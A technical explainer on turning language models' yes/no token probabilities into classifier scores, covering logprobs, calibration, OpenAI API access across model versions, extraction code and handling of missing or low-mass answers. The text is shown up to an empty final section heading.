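# Reading yes/no answers from language models as probabilities, and the overconfidence of GPT models

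## What a yes/no probability from a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these probabilities to write their replies, one word or part of a word at a time. People also use the probabilities directly to sort things into two groups. Suppose a shop wants to find the complaints among its customer messages. It gives a model the message "I ordered the kettle two weeks ago and it still isn't here", asks whether this is a complaint, and tells it to answer only Yes or No. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.93 and "No" almost all of the remaining 0.07.

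Many people who build such systems keep the written answer and discard the number. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, reviewed earlier work on classifying texts with language models, and every study they list used only the written label. Keeping the number makes it possible to adjust how strict the system is afterwards, which matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. But nobody has yet checked whether 0.93 means a 93% chance that the customer is complaining.

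### From tokens to probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A common word is usually a single token, while rarer strings take several. In Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, "positive" is one token but "Positive" is two, as Giovannotti and Gammerman point out in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024). A model's vocabulary is the set of all its tokens, typically tens of thousands or more.

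One run of the model over a text, known as a forward pass, yields a number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit. It can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. For a vocabulary of n tokens with logits u₁ to uₙ, the probability of token k is

P(k) = exp(uₖ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ))

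The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, has an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. In the kettle example, the logit for "Yes" is 2.59 higher than the logit for "No", which makes "Yes" about 13 times as probable, because exp(2.59) is about 13.3. A single forward pass gives the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and every other token, so the shop can compare them without repeating the question.

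Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log probability or logprob. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and lower probabilities have negative logprobs. The 0.93 for "Yes" would appear as −0.073 and the 0.07 for "No" as −2.66. The exponential function converts a logprob back to a probability. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) gives examples in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, "Art" had a logprob of −0.028, or 97.2%, and "Sports" had −4.278, or 1.4%. For a headline about a new smartphone, "Technology" had a logprob of 0.0, or 100% after rounding.

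To write a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Usually it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. If the shop sent the kettle message 100 times, it would get "Yes" about 93 times. The software can change these probabilities by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" and raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.93 to 0.994, while a temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the probability to 0.785. As the temperature approaches 0, the software picks the most probable token every time, so the shop would see "Yes" whether its original probability was 0.51 or 0.999.

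Sampling can produce any token with a probability above zero, including tokens that do not answer the question. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens with "As an AI model I cannot", whose first token is "As". Reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly still gives a score, but if "As" has most of the probability, the score is based on the small probability that remains.

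### Base models, post-training and the chat template

Whether "Yes" is a likely next token depends on how the developer trained the model. The developer first trains it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, the developer does this by training the model on instructions paired with good responses, then using rewards to favour the kind of response that people prefer.

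A base model continues documents, so after the question "Is this message a complaint?" it may well produce another question or the next line of an email. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found that base models put little probability on the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, whereas post-trained models tended to answer with a letter immediately. This makes post-trained models much more convenient for yes/no questions, but post-training also changes how extreme the probabilities are, which is its main drawback for this purpose.

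A post-trained model still continues a single sequence of tokens. A chat template formats that sequence as a conversation, using a fixed pattern of markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Chatbot users never see these markers because the service adds them, but anyone who runs an open model on their own machines has to get them right. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, compares two chat models that were built from the same base model but need different markers. It warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

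The marker that opens the assistant's turn matters most for a yes/no score. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The shop would then be reading the probability that the *customer's* next word is "Yes", which is unrelated to whether the message is a complaint.

### Three quantities behind one number

People use the phrase "the model's probability" for at least three things, and a spreadsheet column with that title could hold any of them.

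The softmax gives the probability that the model writes "Yes", which is 0.93 for the kettle message. This probability is a property of the model, the prompt and the settings, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can read its exact value.

The shop wants the chance that yes is true. A single message either is a complaint or is not, so this chance has to refer to a group. It is the share of complaints among all messages that score about 0.93. The softmax does not give this share. To find it, the shop has to collect such messages, have people judge them by its own definition of a complaint, and count the complaints. The share might be 93% or 70%, and it might change if the shop decided that polite questions about late parcels are not complaints.

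In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model is given a short article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether it contains enough information to answer a given question. For two questions that the article covers only in part, the model answered "False" with 99.14% probability and "True" with 99.59%. According to the guide, such a figure measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct. Wagner and Abend (2025) go further in *Express Your Doubts* and argue that the probability of a reply need not express a belief about the world.

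The remaining quantity is the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose. Confusing this with the probability of "Yes" does no harm when the model writes "Yes", because the two are equal, but when it writes "No", its confidence is the probability of "No". *HealthContradict* (2025), which tests models on health questions, calculates the probabilities of YES and NO, and separately reports the probability of the more probable label.

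If the shop's next message reads "Thank you, the kettle is lovely", and the model answers "No" with a confidence of 0.95, it has given "complaint" a probability of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. This is the class probability, the figure a classifier needs. *MoVa* (2025), a study that sorts texts by the moral values they express, uses the same rule. It keeps the probability if the chosen label is 1 and subtracts it from 1 if the chosen label is 0.

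| Answer the model writes | Confidence in that answer | Class probability of "complaint" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Without the conversion, a list sorted by confidence would put the thank-you note at the top, above the missing kettle. When "Yes" and "No" are the only options, confidence in the chosen answer is never below 0.5. So if none of the scores for a few hundred varied messages is below 0.5, they are almost certainly confidences.

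The subtraction assumes that "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, which is often nearly true. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), where models had to rate patients' risk as HIGH or LOW, variants of those two words together had at least 98% of the probability in every forward pass. To be safe, most users rescale by dividing the probability of yes by the combined probability of yes and no. The result is the yes-score.

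### Turning the score into a decision

A classifier is any procedure that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. When there are two classes, one is called the positive class, usually the one somebody is looking for, which here is complaints. The word "positive" does not imply approval; in content moderation, the positive class is normally content that violates a rule.

A threshold turns a score into a decision: a case counts as a yes if its score is at or above the threshold. The kettle message is classified as a complaint with a threshold of 0.5, but not with a threshold of 0.95. A false positive is a case that the classifier marks as yes when the truth is no, such as a thank-you note sent to the complaints queue. A false negative is a case that it marks as no when the truth is yes, such as a complaint left out of the queue. Raising the threshold can only remove false positives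 and add false negatives, and lowering it can only do the opposite.

Safety filters make both kinds of error. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google model that receives an image and a written policy, must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" to say whether the image breaks the policy, and turns the likelihoods of those two tokens into a score. On Google's test images for violence, GPT-4o mini caught every violation, but about six in ten of the images it flagged were harmless. ShieldGemma 2 missed about one violation in ten, and about one in five of its flags was wrong. Google's team used the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and mentions none for GPT-4o mini, so the comparison may favor ShieldGemma 2, though probably not by much. When the team instead took the more likely word as the answer, ShieldGemma 2's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, fell by only 0.8%.

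Another large group of users has language models grade the output of other models. A developer who wants to know whether thousands of answers are correct, or whether an automated agent has finished its task, can ask a second model for a score. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) includes a set-up in which the judge model can return only one token, Yes or No, and its grade is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

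Language models are well suited to document screening. Researchers writing a systematic review, a survey of all the evidence on a question, have to find the relevant papers among many more irrelevant ones. A false negative is usually the worse error. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a test of language models on this task, explains that missing evidence is harder to recover from than a paper included by mistake, since a researcher checks the included papers anyway. It suggests catching at least 95% of the relevant papers, even if half of what the researcher then reads is irrelevant. Aiming for such a target requires a score and an adjustable threshold. Proboszcz and Cichosz tested several ways of getting a score for screening biomedical articles and recommend token probabilities.

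Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention similar uses in business, including phishing detection and deciding when to pass a case to a human. Their benchmark, *System1-Arena*, has 92,000 questions. They tested 13 open models, reading the scores from the answer tokens, and ten decision models, a newer kind of system that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text.

### Calibration and ranking

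Scores can be good in two separate ways, calibration and ranking. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Giovannotti and Gammerman give the example of 100 predictions that each have a probability of 0.75. If the model is perfectly calibrated, exactly 75 of them are correct. Scores rank well if true yes cases tend to score higher than true no cases, whatever their exact values.

Suppose the shop scores six messages, of which three are complaints. The complaints get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the other three get 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91. The ranking is perfect, since every complaint scores higher than the other three messages, and a threshold of 0.96 separates the two groups. But the scores are poorly calibrated, because they average 0.955 when only half the messages are complaints. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the shop would treat all six as complaints. If the model instead gave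 every message 0.5, its scores would be perfectly calibrated on this set but useless for telling the messages apart.

Whether a model is calibrated depends on which of the quantities above one checks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, distinguish between calibration of the full set of class probabilities and calibration of the confidence in the top answer. The confidence in the top answer can be calibrated even when the class probabilities are not. For example, a model might judge whether each of 200 messages is a complaint, always with a confidence of 0.9. If 80 of its 100 "Yes" answers and all of its 100 "No" answers are right, 180 of 200 answers are correct, and this 90% accuracy matches the confidence. But only 80% of the messages it gave a 0.9 probability of being a complaint are complaints, and none of those it gave a 0.1 probability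 are.

How much calibration matters depends on how the scores are used. If a clerk works down the list from the highest score and stops when the day ends, only the order of the scores matters. If the shop adds up the scores to estimate how many complaints it received, the scores need to be calibrated. The six scores above add up to 5.73, but there were three complaints.

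## Which models and interfaces reveal token probabilities

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Most people instead use a company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send requests over the internet, and they see only the probabilities the company chooses to return. As of December 2026, OpenAI's API returns probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position for some models and none for others, including its most capable ones.

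### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. To score the kettle message, the shop would put it into the model's chat template and run one forward pass, which produces a row of logits for each position in the text. The shop would then apply the softmax to the last row, which is for the next token, and look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which are available even when they are very small.

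The shop can also score an answer that the model would not have written. Suppose the label for yes takes two tokens, as "Positive" does in Llama 2. The shop reads the probability of the first token, adds that token to the text, runs the model again, reads the probability of the second token and multiplies the two probabilities. OpenAI's API lists alternative tokens only for each position in the reply that the model wrote, so if the reply was "Negative", the API does not report a probability for the second token of "Positive".

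The main expense of running an open-weight model is hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one good graphics card, while the largest open models need many cards. Researchers often choose small models for this reason. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), from the AI company Kensho, compares the probabilities of four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

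Some companies, such as Together and Fireworks, run open-weight models for their customers. LangChain, a software library that connects programs to many providers, lets users of its Together and Fireworks clients choose how many top log probabilities to request. Customers don't have to buy hardware, but they get a list of the most probable tokens instead of the full distribution.

### OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2026

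OpenAI added log probabilities to Chat Completions, then its main interface for chat models, on 15 December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). At first a request could return at most five alternatives per position, and the limit is now 20. The longer list helps because the most probable tokens are often variants of a single answer. In an example from OpenAI's guide, GPT-4o mini sorted a headline about a mayor's transport plan into one of four categories. Its two most probable tokens were "Politics" and "Polit", the start of the same word, so the list of two had no entry for the other three categories.

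Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, interrupted this access. OpenAI, which mostly hides those steps from the user, released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, none of the company's reasoning models had returned log probabilities since then, including GPT-5, released in August 2025. The developer who started the thread had used log probabilities to judge how far to trust answers, and lost them by switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

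Kensho's researchers partly attribute the missing log probabilities to the hidden reasoning. There is probably another cause too, because the same forum reply reports that a GPT-5 chat model that did no reasoning also returned none. Log probabilities would be less useful after reasoning anyway, since the final token mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already reached.

Log probabilities became available again with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 13 November 2025. OpenAI's reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting, and GPT-5.1 added the value "none", which makes the model answer immediately. OpenAI did not announce log probabilities for GPT-5.1, but Kensho's researchers obtained them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the effort set to "none". In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another forum thread, a user lists the standard GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as accepting that value, but not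 their Codex, Pro or "chat-latest" variants.

The default also changed from "none" in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to "medium" in GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Developers who had relied on the default then had to choose "none" themselves. GPT-5.6, released in July, also defaults to "medium" and accepts "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* does not mention log probabilities, but they probably work with "none", as they appear to in some GPT-6 models.

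On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, with a notice that it supports neither log probabilities nor the "none" effort setting. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September, both accept "none", and GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, does too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log probability settings unless the effort is "none". This implies that Sol, Luna and Terra return log probabilities at "none", although the guide does not say so outright.

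GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, does not accept "none". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which are covered by OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), do not accept it either. For these two models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to use "low" instead and to leave out every log probability setting. The shop could therefore lose its scores through a routine upgrade from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol.

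Developers can keep using an older model only until it is shut down. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which do no reasoning, will shut down on 14 January 2027, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. The suggested replacements are GPT-6 Luna for the GPT-4.1 models and GPT-6 Sol for GPT-5.1, and both accept "none". A developer who needs a score from Astra has to get it another way, such as by asking it to state a probability, or use a separate service such as OpenAI's Decisions API.

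### Request settings

OpenAI now has two interfaces for text, Chat Completions and the newer Responses, released in March 2025. They use different settings to return token probabilities.

| Purpose | Chat Completions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Return log probabilities | Set `logprobs` to `true` | Add `message.output_text.logprobs` to `include` |
| List alternatives | Set `top_logprobs`, up to 20 | Set `top_logprobs`, up to 20 |
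| Turn off reasoning | Set `reasoning_effort` to `none` | Set `effort`, within `reasoning`, to `none` |

Models that do no reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, do not need the last setting.

In the Responses API, a yes/no score needs both `include` and `top_logprobs`. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from early 2026, a user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Requests with `top_logprobs` alone succeeded but returned no log probabilities. Another user in the thread reports that with `include` alone, the API returns the log probability of the token that the model wrote but no alternatives. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that the two settings together worked with GPT-4.1 nano and 20 alternatives.

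For each token of the reply, the API returns its text, its log probability and a list of alternatives. If the answer is a single word, the shop needs only the first token's list. Different tokens can look identical in a list. In the guide's smartphone example, "Technology" appears twice, with log probabilities of 0.0 and −18.75, probably because one begins with a space. The API also returns each token's bytes, the numbers that encode its characters, so the shop can tell the two apart.

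The list can be shorter than requested, according to OpenAI's reference for Chat Completions. If the model writes a token outside the 20 most probable, the API returns its log probability as −9999.0, a placeholder for "very unlikely". A program that treats this as a real log probability will convert it to a probability of exactly zero.

The log probabilities are also coarser than their many decimal places suggest. Wherever OpenAI's guide prints several alternatives for one position, their log probabilities differ by multiples of 0.125. For the tennis headline, for example, the gap between "Art" and "Sports" is 4.25. The software probably stores logits in a compact format such as bfloat16, which rounds numbers between 16 and 32 to the nearest 0.125. With steps of this size, a score calculated from one "Yes" token and one "No" token could be 0.924 or 0.932, but nothing in between. Someone who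 runs an open-weight model can avoid this by using a more precise format, which takes more memory.

The same request can return different probabilities each time. Chat Completions has a `seed` setting meant to make results repeatable, but OpenAI never guaranteed that it would and now lists it as deprecated. Kensho's researchers found that results tended to change between runs even with a fixed seed, although the overall patterns were fairly stable. Saving the raw log probabilities and the exact model version is therefore worthwhile, so that a later check uses the scores the shop acted on.

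### Faults that users found in early 2026

A few users who tested the API reported on OpenAI's developer forum that requests for log probabilities sometimes failed, even for models that support them. These reports are less certain than the documentation.

The thread about GPT-5.2 began when a developer's requests for log probabilities, which had worked until a few days before, started to fail with a server error. The user who tested four models could not reproduce that exact failure but found a related one. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 worked with one alternative and failed with two or more, while GPT-5.1 worked with five, the most the user tried.

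This fault is awkward for yes/no questions because, with one alternative, the shop would see that "Yes" has a probability of 0.93 but know only that "No" has at most 0.07.

A later post in the thread reports success with 20 alternatives on GPT-5.4, so OpenAI seems to have fixed the fault for that model. The same post shows GPT-5.4 mini still failing, and the thread records no fix for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

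The other fault involves Structured Outputs, a feature that forces a reply to follow a format set by the developer. Many classifiers use it to restrict answers to the allowed labels. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer sent GPT-5.1 the same short message with and without a required format. The API returned log probabilities for nine tokens without the format, but an empty list with it. GPT-5.2 had the same problem, while GPT-4.1 returned log probabilities in both cases. Nobody in the thread reports a fix. The shop can avoid the problem by asking for a one-word answer in the prompt instead of requiring a format.

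The type of error helps distinguish a fault from a deliberate limit. When OpenAI does not offer log probabilities for a model, the API normally rejects the request with error code 400 or 403 and a message such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The fault with several alternatives produced code 500, which means an error on OpenAI's side. An empty result with no error suggests a missing `include` or the problem with Structured Outputs. Because faults come and go, a classifier should check every reply for log probabilities and not assume a score of zero when they are missing.

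### Google and Anthropic

In 2025, Google offered log probabilities for some Gemini models but not others. LangChain's Google client has a setting for them, but not every Gemini model accepts it. A single test request will show whether a particular model does. Anthropic's API had no log probability setting for Claude in 2025, so users had to get a score in other ways.

### Access by model

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except where it names another date.

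| Model | What a user can read | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, run locally | Full distribution | Enough memory for the model |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Top 20 | Until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Top 20 | Effort "none"; users reported faults with several alternatives on GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | Probably top 20 | Effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Top 20, as OpenAI's guide implies | Effort "none" |
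| GPT-5, o-series | Nothing | |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Nothing | |
| Gemini | A list of top tokens for some models | As of 2025 |
| Claude | Nothing | As of 2025 |

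## Extracting and normalising the yes-score

Getting a yes-score takes one request to the model and a few lines of arithmetic. The usual mistakes are reading the wrong position in the reply and leaving out some spellings of "yes" and "no". Both are easy to miss because the result is still a number between 0 and 1.

### The procedure

The prompt should require a one-word answer. The shop could end its prompt with "Is this message a complaint? Reply with exactly one word, Yes or No." Chen and colleagues use a system message (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to tell the model to reply with the label only, and they end each yes/no question with "Reply yes or no."

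The next step is to find the token where the answer starts. This is the first token if the model replies with a single word, but a later one if it replies in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. In the forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user told GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to reply with either `{"answer":"yes"}` or `{"answer":"no"}`. The first three tokens were `{"`, `answer` and `":"`, and the fourth was the yes or no. When the user rewrote the instructions so that the JSON contained extra spaces, the answer moved to the fifth token.

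The developer who started that thread had asked GPT-4.1 to rate texts from 1 to 10. The model almost always wrote 8, yet the developer's list gave "8" a probability of about 0.00000000001, and "7" a higher one. Another user suggested that the list was for the space before the number, where no digit is likely. A program should therefore use the text of the reply to find the answer's position. For JSON, it can join the tokens until they spell everything before the answer, then read the list for the next token.

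A model that writes out its reasoning gives its answer afterwards, so Chen and colleagues read the labels of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, at the end of its reasoning.

The shop then collects every spelling of yes and no. Capitalisation and a leading space both change the token, so "Yes", "yes", " Yes" and " yes" are four different tokens. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open-weight models for random numbers and added the probabilities of each number with and without a leading space. Ansari warns that counting only one version gives a plausible but wrong result, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

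Leaving out some spellings of yes and no can reverse the decision. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.28, "No" 0.40 and "no" 0.01. The yes spellings add up to 0.58 and the no spellings to 0.41, so yes is ahead. Someone who counted only the capitalised spellings would compare 0.30 with 0.40 and read the answer as no.

With Y for the total probability of the yes tokens and N for the total of the no tokens, the shop needs three numbers:

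- yes-score = Y / (Y + N)
- log-odds = ln(Y) − ln(N)
- answer mass = Y + N

The log-odds express the yes-score on a different scale. They are 0 when the score is 0.5, positive when yes is more probable and negative when no is. They are useful because they preserve differences between scores very close to 0 or 1. The answer mass is the total probability the model gave to yes and no. The yes-score does not contain this information, so the shop should store it separately.

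In pseudocode, the whole calculation is:

```
yes_list = []
no_list = []

for each (token, logprob) listed at the answer position:
    if logprob == -9999: skip it
    word = lowercase(token without spaces or punctuation)
    if word == "yes": add logprob to yes_list
    if word == "no":  add logprob to no_list

log_yes = log(sum of exp(l) for l in yes_list)
log_no  = log(sum of exp(l) for l in no_list)

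log_odds    = log_yes - log_no
yes_score   = 1 / (1 + exp(-log_odds))
answer_mass = exp(log_yes) + exp(log_no)
```

The code gets the score from the log-odds, which is mathematically the same as dividing Y by Y + N. It assumes that the list contains at least one yes token and one no token.

Suppose the API returns these probabilities for a message:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.90 |
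| "yes" | 0.03 |
| "No" | 0.05 |
| "no" | 0.01 |

Then Y is 0.93 and N is 0.06. The answer mass is 0.99, the yes-score is 0.93 / 0.99 = 0.939, and the log-odds are ln(0.93 / 0.06) = 2.74. Counting only "Yes" and "No" would have given a score of 0.947.

The same formula works for other pairs of labels. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, ask a model whether an answer is true or false and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

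The token "No" might be the start of a longer answer such as "No idea", which doesn't mean no. Ansari had a similar problem with "1", which can be the start of "17", and solved it by multiplying each probability by the chance that the model stops there. For a yes/no question, it is usually enough to read a sample of the replies and check that they end after one word.

Anyone running an open-weight model should calculate the probabilities at a temperature of 1, because some software applies the temperature before reporting log probabilities.

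### What a low answer mass means

Dividing by the answer mass makes scores comparable, but it hides cases where the model was unlikely to answer yes or no at all. Suppose the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.0093 and the no tokens 0.0006. The yes-score is 0.939, as in the example above, but the model had a 99% chance of writing something else. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), which uses the same kind of score for the words YES and NO, states that the score compares two strings and is not the probability that the model writes YES.

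The most probable token in the list usually shows the cause.

| Most probable token | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "I" or "Sorry" | The model is refusing | Read the full reply and send the case to a person |
| "It" or "Maybe" | The model is hedging, as in "It depends" | Define the category more clearly |
| "Sure" or "Based" | The model is writing an introduction | Demand one word more firmly |
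| A bracket or quotation mark | The model is using a format such as JSON | Read a later position |
| A marker that opens a reasoning block | The model is about to reason | Turn reasoning off, or read the answer after the reasoning |

Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the reasoning marker a probability of 0.99965 with its default settings. The total probability of all valid answers was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so any score based on them would have been meaningless. Ansari turned reasoning off in the chat template and measured again.

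A low answer mass can also indicate a technical fault. Three versions of Google's Gemma 3 gave valid answers a total probability of zero when run on a Mac in float16, a 16-bit number format. Ansari did not find the cause, but got usable results from these models on an Nvidia graphics card with a different number format.

With an open-weight model, the user can also write the beginning of the model's reply. Ansari had models continue from "Answer: ", which leaves no room for an introduction. This does not always help. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, valid answers had a total probability below 0.0001.

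Researchers set very different minimums for the answer mass. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested whether models such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 keep a suggested number in economic games. They added up the probabilities of all valid answers among the five most probable tokens and excluded any result with a total below 0.90 from analyses that needed the full distribution. Ansari used a minimum of 0.10 for the main analyses and a separate limit of 0.0001, below which the calculation divides one near-zero number by another. The 0.0001 limit removed about 10% of the results.

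For a classifier, 0.90 is the more sensible of these minimums. The remaining probability, 1 − (Y + N), belongs to replies that don't start with yes or no. If each of these replies went on to give a clear answer, the answers could all be yes or all be no, so the probability that the model eventually says yes is between Y and 1 − N. In the worked example, this range is 0.93 to 0.94. If Y is 0.47 and N is 0.03, the yes-score is still 0.94, but the range is 0.47 to 0.97. The width of the range is 1 minus the answer mass, so a minimum of 0.90 keeps it to 0.10 or less.

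A researcher can exclude such cases, but the shop still has to handle the message, perhaps by sending it to a clerk. The shop should also count the messages that fall below the minimum and check what they have in common, because refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. For example, if a model tends to refuse when customers swear, the excluded messages will include an unusual number of complaints.

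A high answer mass (the combined probability of the two labels) only means the model followed the format. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) had seven models judge whether images and accompanying text were unsafe, using 15 versions of the prompt. The models were wrong more often on cases where the normalised score changed a lot between versions. Changes in answer mass had no consistent link with mistakes.

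The answer mass from OpenAI's API may be slightly too high. A user in another forum thread, *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, says that OpenAI removes special tokens, such as those that end a reply or call a tool, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. OpenAI's guide does not mention this. If the user is right, a model that was about to call a tool could appear to put all its probability on yes and no.

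### When one answer is missing from the list

OpenAI's API lists at most 20 tokens, so "No" can be missing from the list when the model is confident in "Yes". The code above would then try to take the logarithm of zero. Because the list is sorted from most to least probable, the last token's probability is an upper limit on the probability of any missing token.

Let q be the probability of the 20th token. If "No" is the only missing spelling of no, and no other spelling is listed, N is at most q. The yes-score falls as N rises, so its lowest possible value is the one where N equals q:

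Y / (Y + q) ≤ yes-score ≤ 1

Similarly, the log-odds are at least ln(Y) − ln(q). If Y is 0.98 and q is 0.0001, the score is between 0.9999 and 1, and the log-odds are at least 9.19.

Usually several spellings are missing at once, and with k missing, N can be as high as k × q. If "No", "no" and their two versions with a leading space are all missing, N is at most 0.0004, so the score is at least 0.9996 and the log-odds are at least 7.80. The missing tokens also cannot have more probability than the listed tokens leave over, so the shop should use the smaller of the two limits. If some spellings of no are listed, the shop adds their probabilities to the limit for the missing ones. When yes is missing instead, the same reasoning gives a highest possible score.

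For confident models, q is tiny. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) looked at the first token of longer solutions to problems. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, the most probable first token was about 3 million times as probable as the 20th, and in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B it was about 260,000 times as probable. If the ratios are similar for yes/no questions, the lowest possible log-odds with one missing spelling would be 14.9 for Gemma and 12.5 for Qwen, and both scores would round to 1.0000.

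*MoVa* uses a simpler rule, giving the model's chosen label a probability of 1.0 if the opposite label is missing from the top 20 tokens. With a list this long and a model that follows instructions, the error in the score is usually negligible. But the rule makes the log-odds infinite, which breaks any later calculation that uses them. It also gives 1.0 when both labels have very little probability. If the model is about to refuse, "Yes" might have a probability of 0.001 and the 20th token 0.0005. The true score could then be anywhere from 0.67 to 1, even if only one spelling of "No" is missing.

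MoVa's worked example contradicts its formula, and the formula is the one to follow when copying the rule. In the example, the model answers 0 when asked whether a text involves fairness, and "1" is missing from the list. The formula gives a yes-probability of 1 − 1 = 0, but the example gives 1.0, which would reverse the model's answer when it is most confident of a no.

Another approach is to exclude every case with a missing answer. This removes the cases where the model was most certain, so the remaining ones are harder than average, and the classifier looks worse than it is. Excluding only cases with a low answer mass instead avoids this problem. Montero-Porras and colleagues point out that a model that puts nearly all its probability on one valid answer passes their minimum of 0.90, even if other answers are missing.

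The table compares the rules, assuming that only one spelling is missing.

| Rule | Clear yes: Y = 0.98, q = 0.0001 | Likely refusal: Y = 0.001, q = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calculate the limit | 0.9999 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Exclude if "No" is missing | Excluded | Excluded |
| Exclude if answer mass is below 0.90 | Kept | Excluded |

The best approach is to exclude cases with a low answer mass, then use the limit for the rest. The shop would record the clear yes as "at least 0.9999". Other researchers fill in missing values in similar ways. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives a missing token the lowest log probability in the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to survey questions with people's. It gives a missing option the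 leftover probability, capped at that of the least probable option in the list. That cap does little for a yes/no question, because when "No" is missing, the only option in the list is "Yes".

The limits are unreliable for ranking cases. A message with log-odds of at least 9 is not necessarily less certain than one with log-odds of at least 12, because the difference between the limits may come entirely from the 20th token, which has nothing to do with complaints.

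There is no score if both answers are missing or if the API returns only its placeholder of −9999, which can happen even for tokens the model wrote. In *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a user reports that normal GPT-4o replies began to include tokens, among them ordinary JSON punctuation, with this value and an empty list of alternatives. MoVa's researchers got −9999 for every candidate token from DeepSeek's API, which left them with scores of exactly 0 or 1.

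### Coarse steps and rounding

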